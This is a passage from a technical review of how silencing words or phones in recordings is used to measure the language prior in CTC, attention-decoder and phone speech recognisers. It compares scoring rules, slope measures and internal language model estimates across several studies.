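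The count also depends on how the scorer aligns the two texts. The standard scoring program sclite, from the US standards agency NIST, chooses the alignment with the lowest total penalty, where a substitution adds 4 and an insertion or a deletion adds 3. It would pair the second "lazy" with "dog" as one substitution, because an insertion plus a deletion would add 6. The optional rule would then give 2/7, or 29%.

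Speech recognition has long used optional words. NIST's documentation gives the example of "the", which people often say so quickly that it leaves little acoustic evidence. The reference can mark such a word as optional, so that a recogniser is not penalised for writing it or leaving it out. Zhao and Bell's rule is more lenient, since it also allows a wrong word in that position without penalty.

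Bharadwaj and colleagues use a stricter rule. They delete the silenced phones from the reference and score the output against the rest. If a test silences the *r* in "brick", the reference becomes [b ɪ k]. The output "bick" then has no errors, while "brick" and "bnick" each contain one insertion, for a phone error rate of 1/3. The rule therefore penalises a correct restoration as much as a wrong guess. Under the optional rule, all three outputs would have an error rate of zero.

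Neither rule cleanly separates restoration of the silenced word from errors on the audible words. In one example, Das and colleagues silenced "the", leaving nine audible words, and the model transcribed "republican" as "public and". The strict rule counts a substitution and an insertion, for 2/9. The optional rule counts only 1/9, because the scorer can match "public" to the silenced "the" without counting an error. Both wrong words probably came from the audio of "republican", so making a word optional can leave an error on a neighbouring word uncounted.

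The strict rule has a different problem when masking leaves traces of a sound. If a recogniser picks up the trace of the *n* in "pin" and writes the *n*, it has used acoustic evidence well, but the *n* is scored as an insertion error.

### How filled gaps change the curve

The choice of rule can decide whether a curve rises at all. Imagine a recogniser that transcribes every audible phone correctly and writes one phone in 40% of the gaps. In a test with N phones, pN are silent and (1 − p)N remain in the reference. The recogniser makes 0.4pN insertions and no other errors, so its phone error rate under strict scoring is:

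0.4pN / (1 − p)N = 0.4p / (1 − p)

| Masking rate | Error rate, strict scoring | Error rate, optional scoring |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 10% | 4% | 0% |
| 25% | 13% | 0% |
| 50% | 40% | 0% |
| 70% | 93% | 0% |

The strict curve rises steeply, although the recogniser never gets an audible phone wrong. It also bends upwards, because the number of filled gaps grows while the number of reference phones it is divided by shrinks. Dividing by the number of gaps instead would give a steady 40%, since the recogniser fills the same share of gaps at every rate.

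The same formula holds for the phonetic feature error rate (PFER) that Bharadwaj and colleagues report, as long as an insertion counts as 1, as it does in *POWSM* and *HuPER*. PFER gives restoration extra weight relative to other errors, because confusing two similar phones counts as much less than 1. The formula gives too high a figure when the recogniser also drops audible phones, because the scorer can pair a restored phone with a dropped one and count them as a single substitution.

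Optional scoring therefore mainly measures damage to the neighbouring words, while strict scoring combines that damage with restoration. A strict error rate of 13% at p = 0.25 could come from the imaginary recogniser above, or from one that leaves every gap empty but gets 13% of the audible phones wrong. Both could be relying on a language prior, but the first has lost no accuracy on the audible phones. Researchers need to report insertions separately to tell the two apart. Bharadwaj and colleagues mention that insertion rates followed the same trend as their curves, so restoration must account for some of the rise.

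Optional scoring still penalises some of what a recogniser outputs in a gap. Zhao and Bell say they do not penalise output during the silence, but the rule they describe exempts only one substitution or deletion per silenced word. If the recogniser fills a one-word gap with three words, two count as insertions. An AED that repeats itself in a gap could therefore have a steep curve under either rule.

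### Three ways to measure the rise

Once the curve exists, there are several ways to reduce it to a number:

- **Absolute slope** is the gradient of the fitted line. A slope of 7 means that each additional 10 percentage points of masking adds about 0.7 percentage points to the error rate.
- **Relative increase** is the rise in the error rate divided by the error rate without masking.
- **Error at a fixed masking rate** is simply the height of the curve at one point, such as p = 0.40.

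Three of Zhao and Bell's models rank in a different order on each measure. All three produce their output through CTC, but one was trained jointly with an attention decoder.

| Model | WER at p = 0 | WER at p = 0.40 | Absolute slope | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained wav2vec 2.0, CTC | 4.34% | 7.05% | 6.90 | 62% |
| Transformer from scratch, CTC | 10.53% | 13.31% | 7.01 | 26% |
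| Transformer from scratch, joint training | 7.59% | 11.92% | 10.87 | 57% |

By absolute slope, the jointly trained model is the most sensitive to masking and the other two are almost equal. By relative increase, wav2vec 2.0 is the most sensitive. By error at p = 0.40, the Transformer trained with CTC alone looks worst, but mainly because it made the most errors to begin with.

Error at a fixed masking rate is the least useful of the three measures for finding a language prior, because it mixes the effect of masking with the model's ordinary accuracy. It is useful for practical decisions, such as which recogniser to use on a line that keeps cutting out. The choice between the absolute slope and the relative increase depends on how masking causes errors. If gaps add about the same number of errors whatever the model's error rate without masking, the absolute slope is the fairer comparison.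 If gaps mostly cause errors on words the model was already close to getting wrong, the relative increase is fairer, because a weaker model has more such words. Nobody knows in advance which is closer to the truth. Zhao and Bell's conclusions rest on the absolute slope.

Absolute and relative rises in error rate rank models in much the same order when the models start from similar error rates, as the phone recognisers in Bharadwaj and colleagues' plot do.

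A straight line can also hide where two models differ. Between p = 0 and p = 0.10, the word error rate of the jointly trained Transformer rose by 0.90 percentage points, compared with 0.26 for the one trained with CTC alone. Between p = 0.30 and p = 0.40, the rises were 1.26 and 1.17. The slopes therefore differ mostly at low masking rates, and a test that began at p = 0.30 would have found almost no difference. For this reason, the whole curve is worth publishing, and any comparison of slopes should use the same range of masking rates.

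### Measuring restoration directly

Some newer tests score the silenced word itself. In *Measuring Local Acoustic Contribution in Speech LLMs via Word-Span Counterfactual Interventions*, Sailor, Wang and colleagues (2026) silence one word or short phrase per recording, fading the sound over 20 milliseconds at each edge. They then check whether the missing words still appear in the recogniser's transcript. This gives a restoration rate, which strict scoring mixes with other errors.

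They also measure how much each word's probability depends on its own audio. The recogniser receives the correct transcript up to that word and gives the word a probability, once with the original recording and once with the silenced one. The measure is the average over the word's tokens (the pieces in which the model writes it):

contribution = average of log [ p(token | earlier tokens, original audio) / p(token | earlier tokens, silenced audio) ]

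If a one-token word has a probability of 90% with its audio and 60% without, the ratio is 1.5. If the probability without audio is 1% instead, the ratio is 90. Sailor and colleagues call the local contribution low when the ratio, averaged in this way, is 2 or less. The earlier transcript is correct in both runs, so one misrecognised word cannot cause further errors.

In six current recognisers, 33% to 49% of correctly transcribed single words had a low contribution. When the words' audio was missing, the models still wrote 69% to 96% of the low-contribution words and only 2.5% to 17% of the others, depending on the model and the recordings. The share of low-contribution words had no visible relationship with the word error rate. A low contribution does not prove that the model guessed from language patterns, since the neighbouring sounds may have held enough acoustic evidence.

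A single gap had little effect on distant words. Among audible words at least two words away from the gap, only 1.3% lost at least half their probability, compared with 70% of the silenced targets. This suggests that when the earlier transcript is correct, a gap mostly harms nearby words. Standard masking tests create many gaps at once and let errors spread, so their slopes can be steep even if each gap has only a local effect.

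A model can restore masked words using something other than a general language prior. Lebryk, Ayllon and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models*, silence numbers, such as the "50" in "we also had 50 international US experts". The rest of the sentence gives little reason to expect 50 over 40 or 60. Their baseline is the probability that the model outputs the number when the entire clip is silent but the surrounding text is available. If the audible part of the recording raises that probability, the model is getting information about the missing number from elsewhere in the audio.

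Lebryk and colleagues found that the highest-scoring open models reproduced parts of the reference transcripts even when the relevant audio was missing. They conclude that these models respond to acoustic cues specific to the benchmark, such as the voices of its speakers. A high restoration rate on a widely used test set may therefore partly reflect familiarity with the benchmark. Recordings made after a model's training data was collected are safer for this kind of test.

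## What does masking show about word recognisers?

Zhao and Bell presented their masking study in April 2025. They wanted to know whether CTC models that transcribe words contain an internal language model. They first tried the masking test on a system whose language model they could choose.

### A system with a known language model

The system was a hybrid recogniser, which pairs a neural network for the sounds with a separate language model. Zhao and Bell kept the network fixed and ran it with seven n-gram models in turn. An n-gram model predicts each word from the n − 1 words before it, using counts from a body of text. Three of the models used counts from the transcripts of the training recordings, and the other four used counts from LibriSpeech's separate text collection. *Revisiting the Relation Between Language Model Perplexity and ASR Word Error Rate* (Zeineldeen, Zeyer and colleagues,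 2026) reports that this collection has about 800 million words, 80 times as many as the transcripts.

| Language model | WER at p = 0 | WER at p = 0.40 | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-gram, transcripts | 14.88% | 17.66% | 7.08 |
| Three-gram, transcripts | 13.47% | 17.58% | 10.06 |
| Four-gram, transcripts | 13.34% | 17.39% | 10.03 |
| Large three-gram, text collection | 10.51% | 17.75% | 18.23 |
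| Large four-gram, text collection | 10.10% | 17.66% | 18.91 |

The slope rose with the strength of the language model, as Zhao and Bell had hoped. Switching from the transcripts to the larger text collection raised the three-gram slope from 10.06 to 18.23, while moving from three-grams to four-grams hardly changed the slope with either source.

The WER rises more steeply with the largest model than with the two-gram model because it starts lower and ends at the same figure. As the share of silenced words goes from zero to 40%, the WER rises from 10.10% to 17.66% with the largest model and from 14.88% to 17.66% with the two-gram model. The largest model's lead shrinks from 4.78 percentage points on intact speech to 3.34 points with 10% of the words silenced, 1.48 points with 25% and zero with 40%. With 40% silenced, all seven systems have a WER between 17.39% and 18.24%.

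The slope here reflects the help a language model stops giving as words are masked, rather than errors it adds. A four-gram model works best when it has the three preceding words. At a masking rate of 40%, the word just before an audible word is audible 60% of the time, but all three preceding words are audible only 22% of the time (0.6³). The large model loses more because it helped more to begin with. Up to a masking rate of 30%, the system with the steepest slope also made the fewest errors of the seven. The only hint of harm comes at 40%, where that system does 0.27 points worse than the four-gram model built from the transcripts.

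Zhao and Bell did not run the hybrid system without a language model, so the calibration has no zero point. Some of the two-gram slope of 7.08 must come from lost acoustic context, but how much is unknown. A CTC model with a slope near 7 might therefore have a prior about as strong as a two-gram model's, or none. Its acoustic network also differs from the hybrid system's, which makes the comparison even less exact.

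### More training data, flatter curves

For the first CTC experiment, Zhao and Bell fine-tuned wav2vec 2.0, which had been pretrained on 60,000 hours of untranscribed speech, with CTC on different amounts of transcribed LibriSpeech. Each smaller training set was part of the next larger one. The models output characters.

| Transcribed training data | WER at p = 0 | WER at p = 0.40 | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
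| 10 hours | 14.20% | 25.62% | 28.59 |
| 100 hours | 6.67% | 14.12% | 18.68 |
| 320 hours | 4.79% | 7.97% | 8.02 |
| 640 hours | 4.60% | 7.47% | 7.15 |
| 960 hours | 4.34% | 7.05% | 6.90 |

With more training transcripts, the CTC model's slope falls to about a quarter of its starting value. If the model learns a language prior from its transcripts, more of them should strengthen the prior and steepen the slope, as more text did in the hybrid system.

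The 10-hour result is the most informative. Ten hours of audiobooks contain roughly 100,000 words, yet this model's slope is 1.5 times as steep as that of the hybrid system with a language model built from 800 million words. A strong language prior cannot be the main reason, because 100,000 words is very little text from which to learn one. More likely, the model has learned the sounds of speech poorly and depends on acoustic information from the rest of the recording. It was also trained on much less masked speech. Masks covered 10% of the training data, which amounts to about one hour for the 10-hour model and about 96 hours for the 960-hour model.

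Zhao and Bell's rule for comparing slopes does not apply here, because the 10-hour model has the steeper slope but the weaker acoustics. The falling slopes therefore do not rule out a prior that grows with the training data, since a larger improvement in acoustics could hide its effect on the slope. Zhao and Bell leave several explanations open: the prior may be too weak for masking to affect it much, the acoustics may matter more, or 960 hours may be too little to learn a strong prior.

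The last of these is less plausible than it sounds, at least for simple patterns, because the transcripts of those 960 hours were enough to build a three-gram model that raised the hybrid slope to about 10. CTC training apparently did not make the recogniser depend on these language patterns as much as the hybrid did. The slope still fell slightly between 320 and 960 hours, where the acoustics were already good.

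Zhao and Bell also varied the output units of the 960-hour model, comparing characters with vocabularies of 500, 1,000 and 5,000 word pieces, which are frequent strings of letters and can be whole words. The choice of unit had little effect on the slope, although larger pieces might be expected to encourage a prior because each already contains a familiar letter sequence. The slope was 6.90 for characters and rose to 6.99, 7.04 and 7.20 as the vocabulary grew, a total difference of about 0.1 percentage points of WER at a masking rate of 40%. The order reverses for the relative increase in WER, which was 62% for characters and 54% for 5,000 pieces, because the models with larger pieces made more errors on intact speech.

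### Adding an attention decoder in training

The largest effect came from the training method. Zhao and Bell compared four networks of about 300 million parameters, all trained or fine-tuned on the 960 hours. Two had pre-trained encoders, from wav2vec 2.0 and Whisper, and were trained to transcribe with CTC. The other two started from scratch, one with CTC alone and the other with a CTC output and an attention decoder on the same encoder. They tested this joint model twice, first using only the CTC output and then only the decoder.

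| Model | WER at p = 0 | WER at p = 0.40 | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0, CTC | 4.34% | 7.05% | 6.90 |
| Whisper encoder, CTC | 8.14% | 10.80% | 6.79 |
| From scratch, CTC | 10.53% | 13.31% | 7.01 |
| Joint training, CTC output | 7.59% | 11.92% | 10.87 |
| Joint training, attention decoder | 8.07% | 13.31% | 13.00 |

Silencing 40% of the words adds between 2.66 and 2.78 points to the error rate of each of the three models trained with CTC alone, even though their error rates on intact speech differ by more than a factor of two. Gaps therefore seem to add a nearly fixed number of errors to well-trained CTC models, whatever their accuracy. This is a reason to compare these models by absolute slope rather than relative increase, but the models with 10 and 100 hours of training data do not fit the pattern.

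This pattern does not hold under joint training. Masking raises the joint model's error by 4.33 points through its CTC output and by 5.24 points through its decoder. Without masking, the decoder's error is 2.46 points lower than that of the from-scratch CTC model, but with masking both reach 13.31%. This looks like the hybrid system's result, where a stronger language model gave an advantage that masking removed.

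The CTC output of the joint model starts 2.94 points ahead of the model trained with CTC alone and is still 1.39 points ahead at a masking rate of 40%. This suggests that about half of the gain from joint training depended on intact neighbouring words, and the rest came from better recognition of the sounds. Joint training tends to help in general. *Joint Beam Search Integrating CTC, Attention, and Transducer Decoders* (2024) trained four kinds of decoder on a shared encoder and found that each made fewer errors on LibriSpeech than when trained separately.

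Zhao and Bell did not measure the joint model's acoustic ability separately, but the evidence suggests that it meets the condition of comparable acoustics. It makes fewer errors than the from-scratch CTC model at every masking rate, including those where the context is most damaged. In the experiment with different amounts of training data, better acoustics went with flatter slopes. If the joint model is acoustically better, that alone should have made its slope flatter than 7.01, but its slope is 10.87.

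The models also differed in their output units. The joint model used a vocabulary of 5,000 word pieces, while the from-scratch CTC model used characters. The same change in wav2vec 2.0 moved the slope by only 0.30, compared with a difference of 3.86 here, so the units are unlikely to explain the result. But wav2vec 2.0 was pretrained on 60,000 hours of speech, and a network trained from scratch might be more sensitive to the choice of units. The joint model also came from a standard recipe in the ESPnet toolkit, which may have differed in other ways. Zhao and Bell did not train a CTC-only model from scratch with the same recipe and the same 5,000 pieces, which would settle both points.

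Comparing the joint model's two outputs avoids these problems, because they share an encoder, training data and units. The decoder is worse than the CTC output by 0.48 points on intact speech and by 1.39 points at a masking rate of 40%. Unlike the large language model in the hybrid system, the decoder had no advantage on intact speech, so its steeper slope reflects added harm rather than a lost benefit. A prior in the decoder would produce this, but so would one wrong word leading to the next, or several invented words in a gap, which the scoring rule only partly discounts. The slopes alone don't show how much of the harm comes from each cause.

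It is less clear why an attention decoder should leave a prior in the *encoder*. Zhao and Bell suggest that CTC's independence assumption hinders the encoder from learning a language model, while the attention loss, which makes no such assumption, encourages it. One could equally expect the opposite, since the encoder has no need to model language if the decoder already does.

Whisper is hard to fit with their explanation. Its encoder was trained jointly with an attention decoder on a huge amount of transcribed speech, and Glazer and colleagues traced its bias towards expected words to that encoder. Yet after Zhao and Bell fine-tuned it with CTC, it had the lowest slope of all, 6.79. They take this as a sign that pre-training does not affect the prior, but fine-tuning all 24 layers on LibriSpeech may instead have removed an earlier prior. Running the masking test on the original Whisper with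 its decoder would help distinguish these explanations, but they used only the fine-tuned encoder.

### The dispute over CTC

Researchers disagreed about CTC's internal language model long before anyone tested for it by masking words. *Deep Speech 2* (2015) reports that training an early large CTC system on millions of utterances let the network learn a "powerful implicit language model". Adding an external language model still lowered the system's error rate.

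In *Comparison of Decoding Strategies for CTC Acoustic Models*, Zenkel, Sanabria and colleagues (2017) instead treated a CTC network as an acoustic model, with language knowledge added afterwards, as in a hybrid system. They trained the network on 300 hours of telephone conversations. Taking its most likely character at each time step gave a WER of 37.2%, and adding a word-level language model cut this to 23.6%. In an example they say they hand-picked, the network alone transcribed "he is a police officer" as "he'sapolifefolvisere". With a character-level language model, the output was "he's a police officer".

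"Polifefolvisere" is an unlikely output for a network that has learned English words well. Over the whole test set, the network produced 6,274 words that did not occur in the training text, and adding the character-level language model reduced these to 199. But this was a small recurrent network from 2017. An external language model can also help just by having learned more than the network, so the improvement does not show that the network had learned nothing.

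The same objection applies to a more recent paper, *The Anatomy of the CTC Oracle Gap* (Novosad, 2026), which used a modern CTC model to generate several transcripts of each recording and then tried to pick a better one than the model's first choice. Eleven methods that used only the model's own scores and acoustic features did not reliably improve the results. RoBERTa, a language model trained on text, lowered the WER from 5.96% to 5.42% on the harder LibriSpeech test set. Novosad concludes that the bottleneck is linguistic. But the CTC model's first choice already reflects whatever prior the model has, so using the same model again is unlikely to add much.

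Kanda, Lu and Kawai (2016), in *Maximum A Posteriori based Decoding for CTC Acoustic Models*, tried to find out how much about language a CTC model has learned. They combined its score with that of a word-level language model, then divided by the probability of the phoneme sequence under a small n-gram model to avoid counting the same information twice. Dividing by a unigram model should work best if the network has learned only how common each phoneme is, while a longer n-gram should work better if it has learned which phonemes follow which.

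| Model divided out | WER, English newspaper readings | WER, Japanese lectures |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.56% | 11.08% |
| One-gram | 7.39% | 10.40% |
| Two-gram | 7.25% | 10.26% |
| Three-gram | 7.48% | 10.62% |

The Japanese system used syllables instead of phonemes. The two-gram model did best in both languages, and Kanda and colleagues suggest that the English network had learned knowledge at roughly the two-gram level. In English, the two-gram model's advantage over the one-gram model was only 0.14 percentage points, which is a handful of words in a test set of about 0.7 hours of speech. The result is a little more credible because the models ranked in the same order in Japanese.

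### Estimating a prior that has no part of its own

Later methods try to estimate the internal language model from the recogniser itself. For an AED, Meng, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2020), in *Internal Language Model Estimation for Domain-Adaptive End-to-End Speech Recognition*, run the decoder with zeros in place of its acoustic input and take its predictions as the prior. During recognition each candidate transcript gets the score:

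score(y) = log p(y|x) + λ₁ log p_ext(y) − λ₂ log p_int(y)

Here p_ext is an external language model for the new material, p_int is the estimated internal language model, and λ₁ and λ₂ are weights that engineers tune. In recognisers trained on 30,000 hours of speech, subtracting the internal model cut errors on LibriSpeech by up to 15.5%, compared with adding the external model alone.

A CTC model has no decoder to run in this way. The simplest substitute ignores context. *Reproducing and Dissecting Denoising Language Models for Speech Recognition* (2025) averages the CTC model's output probabilities over every time step in the training data, drops the blank and rescales the rest to add up to 1. If the blank averages 60% and the letter *e* averages 4%, then *e* gets a prior of 4/40, or 10%. The prior of a transcript is the product of its symbols' priors, so "brick" and "kcirb" get the same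 prior.

The masking estimate of Das and colleagues can depend on context, but it came from a jointly trained encoder, which is just the condition in which Zhao and Bell do find a prior. Yang and colleagues worked with a model trained on CTC alone. They built their small imitation of it by a method called knowledge distillation:

1. Train the CTC model as usual and then freeze it.
2. Take a training recording and the first part of a transcript, called the prefix. For each symbol that could come next, add up the CTC probabilities of all transcripts that begin with the prefix and that symbol. Divide by the total for all transcripts that begin with the prefix.
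3. Give the small network the prefix without the recording, and train it to match these probabilities.
4. Repeat over the training data. The same prefix occurs with different recordings, so the small network can do no better than learn an average over them.
5. Use the small network as p_int in the scoring formula, with weights tuned on a development set.

To illustrate the second step with invented numbers, suppose the transcripts that begin with *b* have a total probability of 0.80. Those beginning with *br* have 0.60, those beginning with *bn* have 0.16, and the one-letter transcript "b" has 0.04. Dividing each of these by 0.80 gives the CTC model's probabilities for what follows *b*, which are 75% for *r*, 20% for *n* and 5% for stopping. A CTC model never computes these conditional probabilities when it transcribes, but they follow from the ones it does compute.

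On its own training recordings, a CTC model gives the correct next symbol a probability close to 1, so the small network learns only the training transcripts and nothing about the CTC model. Yang and colleagues tried two remedies. The first silences the audio for 40% of the symbols and trains the small network only at those positions. The second gives half the weight to mismatched pairs, which combine the transcript of one recording with the audio of another, so that the audio no longer reveals the correct next symbol.

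On TED talks, where symbol frequencies had brought the WER down from 15.9% to between 14.7% and 14.9%, the differences between the estimates were as follows:

| Internal language model subtracted | WER, TED talks |
|---|---|
| Language model trained on the transcripts | 14.5% |
| Distillation, no remedy | 14.4% |
| Distillation with silenced audio | 14.0% |
| Distillation with mismatched pairs | 13.8% |

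The first two results are nearly equal, which is consistent with the problem. The remedies gain another 0.4 to 0.6 points, so the small network seems to have learned something particular to the CTC model and not just the text it trained on. On LibriSpeech itself, every estimate worked about equally well, with a WER of 4.8% to 5.0% on the harder test set, compared with 5.3% without subtraction. Yang and colleagues think this is because subtraction also makes a recogniser leave out fewer symbols, which does not require a precise estimate.

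The useful context appears to be short. In a further test, a small network given only the preceding word piece reached 14.2%, compared with 13.8% for one given all the preceding pieces. Most of the gain over symbol frequencies therefore came from the immediately preceding piece. This agrees with what Kanda and colleagues found with phonemes and syllables nine years earlier.

Zeineldeen and colleagues, some of whom also worked on the distillation study, accept that CTC encoders learn an internal language model, but their experiments suggest that it is weaker than an AED's. They added external language models of very different quality to both kinds of recogniser. They measured quality by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options a language model is left with at each step, so lower is better. External models with a perplexity above about 100 made almost no difference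 to the AED. Its own prior had an estimated perplexity of 110, so these models could add little to it. In the same range, the CTC recogniser kept improving as the external models got better. According to their fitted lines, halving the perplexity of a poor language model would cut the CTC recogniser's errors by about 6% and the AED's by less than 1%. The two recognisers also differed in size, so the difference is not due to architecture alone.

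### Having a prior and depending on it

Part of the dispute comes from two meanings of "internal language model". Yang and colleagues define it as the recogniser's output averaged over all recordings:

p_int(y) = Σₓ p(x) p(y|x)

A flawless recogniser that used only the sound of each phone would write "brick" exactly as often as people say it. Averaged over real speech, its output would match the distribution of spoken English perfectly, so by this definition it would have an excellent internal language model. Yet its masking curve would be flat. Zhao and Bell grant that any model of p(y|x) implies some prior. They test whether the recogniser relies on that prior.

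Subtraction experiments bear on that question less directly. Dividing by a prior would change nothing for the flawless recogniser, which already gives the correct transcript a probability of 1. It helps only where the sound leaves several transcripts plausible and the prior has determined which one the model outputs. The improvement on TED talks is therefore evidence that a pure CTC model depends on context to some extent, and it is consistent with a masking slope near 7. Zhao and Bell conclude that the prior in CTC models is "relatively weak", and Yang and colleagues chose a small network for their estimate because they assumed the same.

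Restricting the encoder to a short stretch of audio has a much larger effect, but is hard to interpret. Zeineldeen and colleagues limited a CTC encoder to a window of 0.3 seconds, little more than one word, and its WER rose from 5.00% to 40.83%. An external language model reduced this to 18.05%, a relative improvement of 55.8%, compared with 22.2% when the encoder had all the audio. They suggest that the short window may have weakened the encoder's internal language model, so the external one helped more. But the window also removes neighbouring sounds and most of the evidence about the speaker's voice, and a language model can correct errors whatever caused them.

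Zhao and Bell's test would also largely miss a model's reliance on which sounds or letters follow each other *within* a word. They silence whole words, so every word they score still has all its own sounds. A CTC model could rely heavily on these patterns and lose little when the next word disappears. The short-range patterns that Kanda and colleagues and Yang and colleagues found are partly of this kind, and so is the English rule against *bn*. A test has to silence single phones to disturb such patterns.

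## What does masking show about phone recognisers?

Silencing single phones is a good test for phone recognisers because they are meant to transcribe the sounds a speaker actually produced. Transcribing "bnick" as "brick" is therefore always an error. But most phone recognisers are trained on transcripts that nobody made by listening to the recordings.

### Learning from dictionary pronunciations

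Human phonetic transcripts are scarce, so researchers use software to convert ordinary written transcripts of speech into phones, a step known as grapheme-to-phoneme conversion (G2P). *ZIPA* (Zhu, Samir and colleagues, 2025) used G2P to build IPAPack++, a 17,132-hour collection of speech in many languages.

The software works only from the spelling, so it gives a word the same phones whoever says it. *POWSM* gives the example of "crayon", which Americans pronounce in at least three ways, including the one-syllable "cran". The CMU Pronouncing Dictionary, a standard source for English, lists only one pronunciation.

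If the dictionary lists "crayon" with two syllables and a speaker in the training data says "cran", the label contains a vowel that is missing from the recording. A recogniser can only learn to write that vowel by working out the word from the other sounds, so training on such labels encourages it to use context. Training on other labels encourages it to ignore differences between sounds. For example, most Americans pronounce the *t* in "water" as a quick tap, but a dictionary may list a plain *t*. A recogniser can learn to write *t* for every tap without using the neighbouring sounds.

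Masking should expose the habit behind "crayon", because that habit depends on context that silence removes. It would miss the habit behind "water", which produces the same errors at every masking rate. Those errors raise the whole error curve without making it steeper, so a flat curve doesn't guarantee a faithful transcript.

*POWSM* presents a phone recogniser with an autoregressive decoder and uses rules to add detail to the model's English labels. One rule marks a puff of air after *p*, *t* and *k* at the start of a word, and another marks vowels as nasal before nasal consonants. English speakers tend to speak this way, but the rules have no exceptions, so the labels are more regular than the speech. The paper describes the model as "neither strictly phonemic nor phonetic".

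POWSM can take written text as an extra input, so we can measure how much the dictionary form of a word influences its transcription. On conversational American English, its phonetic feature error rate (PFER) was 12.7% from the audio alone, 16.4% from audio and text together, and 23.4% from the text alone. In one recording, the speaker says something like "so", which the written transcript leaves out. POWSM transcribed it from the audio alone but omitted it when it also had the text.

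The model also takes a language label as input. On VoxAngeles, a set of recordings from 95 languages, its PFER was 17.1% with the label "unknown" and 19.9% with "English". The audio was the same in both runs, so the extra errors must come from what the model associates with English.

Training on untranscribed speech first may weaken the dictionary's influence. *An Empirical Recipe for Universal Phone Recognition* (Bharadwaj, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares two copies of one network trained on IPAPack++, one starting from scratch and the other from XEUS, a speech network pretrained on about 4,000 languages. On the accented English of the Speech Accent Archive, the pretrained copy had a PFER of 8.8%, against 11.2% for the other, and it did better on 187 of 192 accents. Both copies learned from the same labels, so the labels alone don't determine how well a model handles an accent. However,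 the pretrained copy may just be better at recognising sounds in general.

### The TIMIT experiment

Bharadwaj and colleagues ran their masking test, part of the PRiSM benchmark, on four families of specialised phone recogniser. The last column gives each model's PFER on TIMIT, the American English test set, before any masking.

| Family | Pretraining | Phone training data | Training loss | PFER, intact TIMIT |
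|---|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0 (three models) | Untranscribed speech | 7 languages for one model, 40 or more for two | CTC | 13.2%, 13.5%, 16.3% |
| ZIPA (two models) | None | IPAPack++, plus machine-labelled speech for one model | Consistency-regularised CTC | 13.1%, 13.1% |
| POWSM | None | IPAPack++ | CTC and attention decoder | 13.7% |
| POWSM-CTC | None | IPAPack++ | CTC at the final and intermediate layers | 13.1% |

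The machine-labelled speech comes from noisy-student training, in which an existing model transcribes new recordings and its transcripts become training data. *Evaluating Bias in Phoneme-Based Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2026) reports about 11,000 hours of this speech in more than 4,000 languages. The transcripts carry over any prior in the existing model. The masking plot has a single curve for the ZIPA family, so it can't show whether the extra data made the slope steeper.

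All four curves start at a similar PFER. At higher masking rates, POWSM and ZIPA make more errors than the wav2vec 2.0 models and POWSM-CTC. The results appear only as a plot, so the order of the model families is more certain than the size of the gaps between them. Still, masking separates the ZIPA models from POWSM-CTC, which ordinary scoring could not do because all three score 13.1% on intact TIMIT.

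Bharadwaj and colleagues add that insertion rates follow the same order as the curves, so POWSM and ZIPA output more phones than the other two families where the recording is silent.

Under strict scoring, a small difference in how often models fill gaps could produce a large difference between the curves. With 70% of phones silenced, filling one more gap in every 23 adds 10 percentage points to the error rate, if an insertion counts as much as a completely wrong phone. The experiment is good evidence that ZIPA and POWSM restore more missing phones, but it doesn't show whether they also misrecognise more of the audible ones.

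The table shows that neither training on dictionary pronunciations nor a lack of pretraining is enough to produce a steep curve. POWSM-CTC learned from the same dictionary pronunciations as ZIPA and POWSM, and like them it had no pretraining, yet it has one of the flatter curves.

According to the plot's caption, encoder-only models trained with CTC keep their acoustic fidelity at high masking rates. ZIPA does not, although it is an encoder-only model trained with a form of CTC. Bharadwaj and colleagues acknowledge this in their discussion and offer separate explanations for the two families with steep curves, citing error propagation through the decoder for POWSM and the training loss for ZIPA.

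### POWSM against POWSM-CTC

The closest comparison in the experiment is between POWSM and its CTC variant, which Bharadwaj and colleagues say "differ only in architecture". Both use the same type of encoder and the same collection of speech. POWSM learned phone recognition, ordinary speech recognition, and conversion from spelling to phones and back with the help of the audio. The model card for ESPnet's *POWSM-CTC* lists the same four tasks, so the extra tasks don't seem to explain POWSM's steeper curve.

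Other differences remain. POWSM's training loss gives a weight of 0.3 to CTC and 0.7 to the attention decoder. POWSM-CTC has no attention loss. In its place it has extra CTC losses partway up the encoder, in a scheme of this form:

L = L_CTC(final layer) + λ · average of L_CTC(intermediate layers)

Here λ sets the weight of the intermediate layers. The encoders also differ in what they learn to output. POWSM's encoder always learns to output phones, and its decoder produces the spelling. POWSM-CTC has no decoder, so its encoder must also produce spelling when the task requires it. The two papers also report different amounts of training, about 200 GPU-hours for POWSM and 600 for POWSM-CTC, possibly on different hardware.

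*An Empirical Recipe for Universal Phone Recognition* trained the same pretrained encoder with several of these losses and measured the average PFER on three English test sets and three sets in other languages, which gives some idea of how much the losses matter.

| Training and use | English | Other languages |
|---|---|---|
| Plain CTC | 10.5% | 18.8% |
| CTC with intermediate losses | 10.5% | 18.5% |
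| CTC and attention decoder | 13.2% | 18.9% |
| The same model with its decoder switched off | 10.8% | 21.1% |

Intermediate losses hardly change ordinary accuracy, so they are unlikely to explain a large difference between POWSM and POWSM-CTC. They could still affect the masking slope, which this experiment did not measure.

The last two rows are a cleaner test of a decoder than POWSM against POWSM-CTC, because they differ only in whether the decoder is used. Using it makes results 2.4 percentage points worse in English and 2.2 points better in the other languages. The improvement only makes up for joint training having left the encoder weaker on those languages, where the model with its decoder does no better than plain CTC. It is therefore not evidence that a language prior helps with unfamiliar languages.

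Nobody has published a masking test of POWSM with the decoder on and off. Zhao and Bell did make this comparison with their word recogniser, and the decoder had a steeper slope than the CTC output of the same network. This is some evidence that POWSM's decoder causes at least part of its curve.

There is also evidence from POWSM itself. When it transcribes, it combines the scores of its CTC output and its decoder, normally with a weight of 0.3 on CTC. *POWSM* reports what happens when that weight rises and the decoder counts for less:

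| Test set | CTC weight 0.3 | CTC weight 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Italian, as in training | 1.7% | 2.1% |
| English from southern England | 18.2% | 17.7% |
| VoxAngeles, 95 languages | 17.6% | 19.3% |
| Tusom2021, one language of India | 33.5% | 22.9% |

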